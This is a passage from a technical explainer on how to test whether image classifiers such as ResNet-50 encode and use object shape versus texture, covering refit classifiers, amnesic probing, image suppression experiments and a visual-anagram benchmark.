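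3. Fit another to the stylized photographs with the same scaling, optimizer and search over penalties, and a third to a mixture.
4. Repeat the second and third steps on an earlier layer, such as the pre-pool activations.
5. Train the whole network on the same stylized photographs, starting from the same weights. This shows how much changing the features adds.
6. Report shape match, texture match and accuracy on ordinary and on unseen stylized photographs for every version. The cue-conflict images should come from a different style-transfer method than the fitting images.

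The comparison between the classifier fitted to stylized images and the control can come out in several ways:

| Result of the refit on stylized images | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Shape match rises about as much as when the whole network trains | The features were adequate, and the original classifier gave shape too little weight |
| Shape match rises, but much less than when the whole network trains | Some shape was usable, and the rest required new features |
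| Shape match stays flat and texture match falls | The classifier stopped relying on texture without gaining shape, although shape bias rises |
| Neither changes, and accuracy on unseen stylized images is low | The features may not separate stylized objects at all, or the fit may have failed |
| Shape match rises from the pre-pool layer but not from the post-pool layer | Pooling discarded the usable shape information |

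Kirichenko and colleagues' ResNet-50 fits either the second or the third row. Counting how many cue-conflict images the refitted classifier labels by shape would show which, without further training.

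## Testing whether the encoded shape affects decisions

A refitted final layer shows what a different classifier could do with a network's features, but the network's own classifier might not use the same shape information. To test whether it does, an experimenter has to alter that information, in either the activations or the image, and see whether the network's labels change.

### Properties that a network encodes without needing them

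The clearest evidence that networks encode things they don't need comes from language. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They then built versions of the training set in which a grammatical property couldn't help. For verb tense, they kept only the 69,652 of 392,702 pairs with both sentences in the past tense, so a network trained on them gains nothing from telling past from present.

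Tense was still just as easy to read out. In one architecture, a probe recovered it 82.8% of the time from the network trained on past-tense pairs and 82.9% of the time from a network trained on an equally large mixed sample (chance is 50%). The same held for whether a sentence's subject was singular (78.8% and 79.5%). The filter's tense labels agreed with the probing benchmark's only 89% of the time, but a few stray sentences can't plausibly explain a match that close.

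Most of the tense information came from the networks' starting word vectors, which other researchers had trained on a different task. With random starting vectors, probe accuracy fell to about 63% for both networks. The pretrained vectors can't explain the tense information that remained, and the amount was the same whether or not tense was useful.

Ravichander and colleagues also built a task from strings of the letters a and b, in which the answer depended only on whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect the c well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Networks with fewer hidden units encoded the c less well but did the task equally well, so spare capacity seems to encourage networks to encode irrelevant information. ResNet-50's post-pool layer, with 2,048 activations, has plenty of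 spare capacity.

Hermann and Lampinen's Trifeature networks are the image counterpart. Features that were useless for the task remained decodable above chance after training.

### Deleting a property and watching the output

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed deleting the decodable property to see whether the network's behavior changes. They deleted grammatical properties from the activations that feed the word-prediction step of BERT, a language model.

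Their deletion method trains a linear classifier to predict the property, then removes the activations' components along the directions given by the classifier's weights. It trains a new classifier on what is left and repeats this until no linear classifier beats guessing the most common label. Because any deletion might do damage, they also removed the same number of random directions as a control.

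| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
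| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Before any deletion, BERT predicted words with about 94% accuracy. Deleting coarse part of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, while a random deletion of equal size lowered it by about 4, so the network clearly uses that property. A probe finds phrase boundaries easily, but the word predictions clearly don't need them at that point in the network. The test is uninformative for grammatical relations because it removes 738 directions, and BERT has only 768 activations per word, so removing that many ruins the predictions whichever directions they are.

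Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with importance, and their rank correlation across the six properties is close to zero. But they used raw accuracy, which makes named entities look highly decodable because most words aren't named entities. Subtracting the most common label's share from each probe accuracy gives a rank correlation of about 0.77 with the drop in word accuracy. Six properties are too few to trust either number. The phrase boundaries are stronger evidence, since one decodable but unused property is enough to show that decodability doesn't imply use.

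### Deleting the directions of a shape readout

Hermann and colleagues did not delete any part of their networks, while Islam and colleagues deleted units but then scored their own mask readouts rather than the network's labels. The following procedure adapts Elazar and colleagues' method to ResNet-50's post-pool layer, whose output goes straight into the final classifier.

1. Fit a 16-way linear readout to the shape labels of images whose texture varies independently of shape. Call its table of weights $V$, with 16 rows and 2,048 columns.
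2. Remove the directions that the readout uses. With $\bar h$ as the average activations over all images and $^{+}$ as the pseudoinverse, the edited activations are

$$h' = \bar h + P(h - \bar h), \qquad P = I - V^\top (VV^\top)^{+} V$$

3. Fit a new readout to the edited activations and delete its directions too. Stop when accuracy on unseen photographs is close to 6.25%.
4. Pass $h'$ to the network's original final classifier, without retraining it. Record shape match, texture match, ImageNet accuracy and the change in the class probabilities.
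5. Repeat step 4 with equally many random directions, over several draws.
6. Fit a texture readout before and after the deletion and compare its accuracy.

The average $\bar h$ stays in place because ResNet-50's activations are never negative, so their average is far from zero. Deleting part of it would shift every image's scores by the same amount and could change labels without removing any information about shape.

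Each round removes at most 15 directions, because the 16 rows of weights in a penalized readout add up to zero. Elazar and colleagues needed 7 to 22 rounds, depending on the property, and 22 rounds here would remove up to 330 of the 2,048 directions. But they trained on 100,000 words, while a split of the cue-conflict set has only about 716 training images. Those images span at most 716 dimensions, so 48 rounds could delete everything that distinguishes them, including texture. Stylized photographs of the 16 categories would supply far more training images in which texture doesn't predict shape, and the cue-conflict images could then be kept for testing.

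At the post-pool layer the effect on the scores has a simple form. The final classifier computes $z = Wh + b$, so the deletion changes the scores by

$$z' - z = -W(I - P)(h - \bar h)$$

This is exactly zero if the shape directions all lie in the null space of $W$, and the deletion then changes no label.

An earlier layer such as AlexNet's pool3 is harder to test. The method removes only what a linear classifier can find, so later layers can rebuild the deleted information from what remains. When Elazar and colleagues deleted coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the following layers lost only 6 to 13 points. So if AlexNet's labels survive a deletion at pool3, the experimenter also has to fit a shape readout at fc7. If shape is readable there, the deletion failed, and the unchanged labels don't show whether the network uses shape.

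### Why labels alone can miss an effect

Checking only whether labels change can miss shape's effect on a classifier's scores, as the two-activation layer from the discussion of refitting shows. The first activation encodes shape (±1), the second encodes texture (±3), and the classifier weights them by 0.1 and 0.3. A cat photograph has activations (1, 3) and scores 1.0. Deleting shape lowers the score to 0.9, and the image is still labeled "cat". A cat with elephant skin scores −0.8 before the deletion and −0.9 after it, and is labeled "elephant" both times. Shape contributes to every score in this network, but deleting it doesn't change the label of either kind of image.

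The same thing could easily happen in ResNet-50, because few cue-conflict images get their shape label. Kim and colleagues found that when ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose among all their labels, their top choice matched the shape for only 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture for 21%. A deletion can't lower that 4% by much. It's better to measure the change in the probability of the shape category, and to include silhouettes or line drawings, where no texture outweighs the shape.

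### What else the deletion removes

The main objection to deletion, which Elazar and colleagues raise themselves, is that it can remove more than the property it targets. Networks may not store a property separately from everything related to it, and a classifier can rely on any feature that correlates with the label.

With shape, how bad this gets depends on the choice of images. Suppose the experimenter fits the "shape" readout to ordinary photographs, in which cats always have fur. In the two-activation layer, that readout learns (1, 3), the same direction the network's classifier uses. Deleting it sets every image's score to zero. The experimenter would conclude that the network depends entirely on shape, even though texture accounted for nine tenths of what the deletion removed from a photograph's score.

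Cue-conflict images prevent this mistake but not a subtler one. Take a layer in which shape is $s = \pm 1$, the strength of the texture is $t$ (bell-shaped, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and the two activations are

$$h_1 = s + \tfrac{t}{2}, \qquad h_2 = \tfrac{t}{2}$$

A shape readout can use $h_1 - h_2 = s$ and make no mistakes. Deleting that direction replaces both activations with their average, $(s + t)/2$. The sign of this average still matches $s$ in 84% of images, so the procedure runs a second round and deletes the average too. Both activations are then zero, so a procedure meant to delete shape has also removed all the texture.

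In a layer with 2,048 activations, the random-direction control would not detect this, because a few random directions barely overlap with the texture directions. Step 6 would detect it. If the texture readout loses accuracy along with the shape readout, a change in the labels can't be attributed to shape.

As a different check, Elazar and colleagues gave the network the true value of the deleted property as extra inputs, retrained its last step and looked at whether accuracy recovered. It did for coarse part of speech, but it reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so that deletion had removed more than intended. This check wouldn't work for shape, because the shape label of an ordinary photograph is almost the answer to the classification task. A network given "cat" as an extra input would recover much of its accuracy whatever the deletion had destroyed.

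Ravichander and colleagues describe an asymmetry that also applies to shape. A network that keeps its accuracy after losing a property doesn't need that property, provided that the deletion worked, but a drop in accuracy may have another cause.

Replacing the shape information gives a more specific prediction than deleting it. An experimenter could replace the shape component of a cat image's activations with that of a clock image and leave the rest unchanged. If the network uses shape, the probability of "clock" should rise more than that of other classes, whereas general damage to the activations would be unlikely to favor "clock".

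### Removing cues from the photographs

Changing the image avoids having to choose which directions to delete, but the experimenter must then remove shape from a photograph without harming its texture. Burgert and colleagues changed images to remove shape, texture or color, and argue from the results that ImageNet-trained networks are not inherently texture-biased.

The test used 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 16 categories. Shape was suppressed by cutting each photograph into a grid of square patches and shuffling them. A 3 × 3 grid disturbs the overall outline ("global shape"), and a 6 × 6 grid, with patches about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up the parts ("local shape"). A bilateral filter suppressed texture by smoothing it, and converting to grayscale suppressed color. Twenty people saw the images for 200 milliseconds each and picked a category from a grid of written names, instead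 of the silhouette-like icons used in the original experiment.

These are the accuracies on altered images as a percentage of the accuracy on the originals:

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Grayscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
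| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer convolutional network) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when the filter smoothed the texture and almost three quarters when the 6 × 6 shuffle broke up local shape. Burgert and colleagues infer that it relies mainly on local shape. Modern training, with stronger augmentation and a longer schedule, removed much of this reliance in the same architecture.

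Several further results suggest that the networks rely more on shape than on texture. Of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, 88% lost more accuracy from the 6 × 6 shuffle than from the filter. The classes that survived shuffling unusually well included corn, zebra, guacamole and stone wall, as expected if shuffling leaves texture intact. When the researchers suppressed two cues at once, networks kept the most accuracy with only shape left, less with only texture, and almost none with only color. The method can also detect reliance on texture, which was much greater in ResNet-50s trained from scratch on satellite and aerial images than in those trained on everyday photographs.

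The evidence against their conclusion mostly concerns whether the experiment damaged shape and texture equally. By the researchers' own measures, the 6 × 6 shuffle left 18% of the shape information, while the filter left about half of the texture information. The two measures use different units, but the shuffle seems to have done more damage. When Jiang and colleagues matched the levels of damage, their results favored texture. The texture measure also can't exceed 100%, so the new edges that shuffling adds can hide a loss of real texture.

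Shuffling also creates lines where the patches meet. Burgert and colleagues measured the effect of these lines by copying them onto intact photographs. With an 8 × 8 grid, the lines alone brought the basic ResNet-50 down to 54.0%, compared with 6.9% for the full shuffle, so they could account for about half of the loss. For the ResNet-50 with modern training and a 4 × 4 grid, the figures were 87.0% and 83.7%, so the lines could account for most of the small loss. The researchers note that the lines also interrupt some contours, so they are not a neutral control.

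The ResNet-50 may be less texture-biased than a standard one. According to the appendix, the researchers trained their ResNet-50s from scratch on random crops covering at least 30% of each photograph. Standard crops can be much smaller, and Hermann and colleagues found that small crops lower shape bias.

Kim and colleagues object that suppression of this kind doesn't fully account for fine-grained texture, but their own benchmark partly supports the suppression results. It gave ResNet-50 a texture preference of 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

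### Why suppression and conflict can disagree

Both results could be correct, because suppression tests whether the remaining cues are enough for the classifier to give the correct label, while conflict images test which cue outweighs the other.

In the two-activation layer, the score for a cat photograph is 0.1 from shape plus 0.9 from texture. If a filter removes all of the texture, the score falls to 0.1 and the label is still "cat". The network keeps all of its accuracy without texture, although texture contributes nine times as much as shape and determines the label of every conflict image. So the 79.5% of its accuracy that ResNet-50 kept under filtering is no reason to doubt its texture bias on conflict images, particularly since that filter leaves half of the texture in place.

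The shuffle result is harder to dismiss. In the same example, removing shape doesn't lower accuracy either, yet ResNet-50 kept only 27.6% of its accuracy after the 6 × 6 shuffle. Even allowing for the lines, its labels must depend on something that crosses the borders of 37-pixel patches. That could be contours, as Burgert and colleagues believe, or texture whose pattern is larger than one patch. The experiment shows that local arrangement affects the labels of ordinary photographs, but it doesn't show that shape has more weight than texture when the two disagree.

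### A test of whole-object shape

Local shape is a much weaker notion than the shape of a whole object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes a test of whole-object shape. The researchers used an image generator to make 72 pairs of pictures covering nine animal categories. The two pictures in a pair are made from the same 16 square pieces, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other.

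A network scores a point only if it labels both pictures of a pair correctly. Random guessing would succeed on 1 pair in 81. A classifier that looks at the pieces and ignores their arrangement has to give both pictures the same label, so it scores zero. Weakening a network's response to texture raises its shape bias but doesn't by itself raise this score.

| Network | Pairs with both pictures correct |
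|---|---|
| BagNets with 9-, 17- and 33-pixel patches | 2.8%, 1.4% and 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
| Vision transformer trained on labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2 transformer, trained without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP transformer, trained on images with captions | 77.8% |

The BagNets are a control for whether a network could recognize the animals from cues at the seams between pieces, because their patches can straddle those seams. They did barely better than chance, although the largest one labels 61% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

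Stylized training and adversarial training, which makes a network robust to tiny malicious changes in its input, both raised shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on the anagram score. Across 86 networks, shape bias and the anagram score had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

With 72 pairs, the standard error of ResNet-50's 16.7% is about 4.4 points, so the test would probably miss a small gain from stylized training, but it would almost certainly detect one comparable to the jump in shape bias from 22% to 81%. The pictures are also black-on-gray paintings of animals, and a network might encode the arrangement well and still fail to name the animal. A low score is therefore better evidence about the labels a network assigns than about what its layers encode.

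The researchers also compared how similar the networks' activations were for different pairs of pictures. In ResNet-50, two pictures made of the same pieces had more similar activations than two pictures of the same animal at every layer, including the last. In EVA-CLIP, another transformer trained with captions, the same-animal pairs became more similar than the same-pieces pairs in the later layers. Like the neighbor votes, this comparison shows what dominates the distances between activations, and a readout might still find the arrangement of the pieces.

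### What "shape-biased" and "shape readout" can mean

A network can have a high shape bias without recognizing whole outlines. A cat's ear or the rim of a wheel may be enough, and style transfer preserves many such pieces of contour. Stylized ResNet-50s fit this description because they have a high shape bias but nearly unchanged anagram scores. The anagram researchers mapped which parts of an image most influenced one of these networks and found small fragments rather than the whole object.

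Shape bias can also rise for reasons that have little to do with shape. Removing the background texture from test images raises it without changing the network. Adversarial training also raises it, although Kim and colleagues found that the training had no significant effect on shape preference for their contour drawings and texture patches (p = 0.49).

The same doubt applies to a "shape readout". It learns to predict which object gave a cue-conflict image its shape, and pieces of contour may be enough for that. The BagNet-17 check doesn't settle this, because parts such as wheels are larger than the patches BagNet-17 sees. "Contour readout" might be the safer name until someone tests it on images with the pieces rearranged.

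Two such tests would need no new kinds of images. In the first, the experimenter would fit a readout to intact cue-conflict images, then score it without refitting on the same images with their patches shuffled and on unshuffled copies with only the grid lines added. Any accuracy that remains after shuffling comes from the pieces. In the second, the experimenter would fit a readout to photographs of the nine animals and test it on the anagram pairs. If a layer's activations record only which pieces are present, the readout will give both pictures in a pair the same label, so it will never get both right. Before relying on a failure here, the experimenter should check that the readout can name single animals painted by the same generator.

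The anagram test might also show where the network loses the arrangement of the pieces. If every channel responded only to what lies within one piece, average pooling would give the same activations for both pictures. ResNet-50's late channels respond to areas much larger than one piece, so their averages can differ. Comparing pair scores from pre-pool and post-pool readouts would show how much information about the arrangement survives pooling.

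### Claims and the tests they need

| Claim about shape | Test | Controls | What could produce the result anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Encoded:** a weighted sum of the layer's activations gives the shape label | Readout accuracy on photographs that the readout hasn't seen, against 6.25% | Labels shuffled by photograph, and a readout from pixels | Recognition of familiar outlines |
| **Learned:** training made the label easier to read out | The same readout on trained and untrained networks of one architecture | Several random initializations, with the same search over settings | A badly scaled untrained network, which makes the baseline too low |
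| **Used:** the network's own labels depend on that information | Delete or replace the shape directions and rerun the original classifier, or suppress shape in the image | Equally many random directions, texture accuracy before and after, and grid lines without shuffling | Damage to texture or to the image as a whole |
| **Global:** the information concerns the arrangement of the whole object | Pairs of pictures made from the same pieces, for the network's labels and for the readout | A network limited to small patches, and single pictures in the same style | Cues at the seams between pieces |
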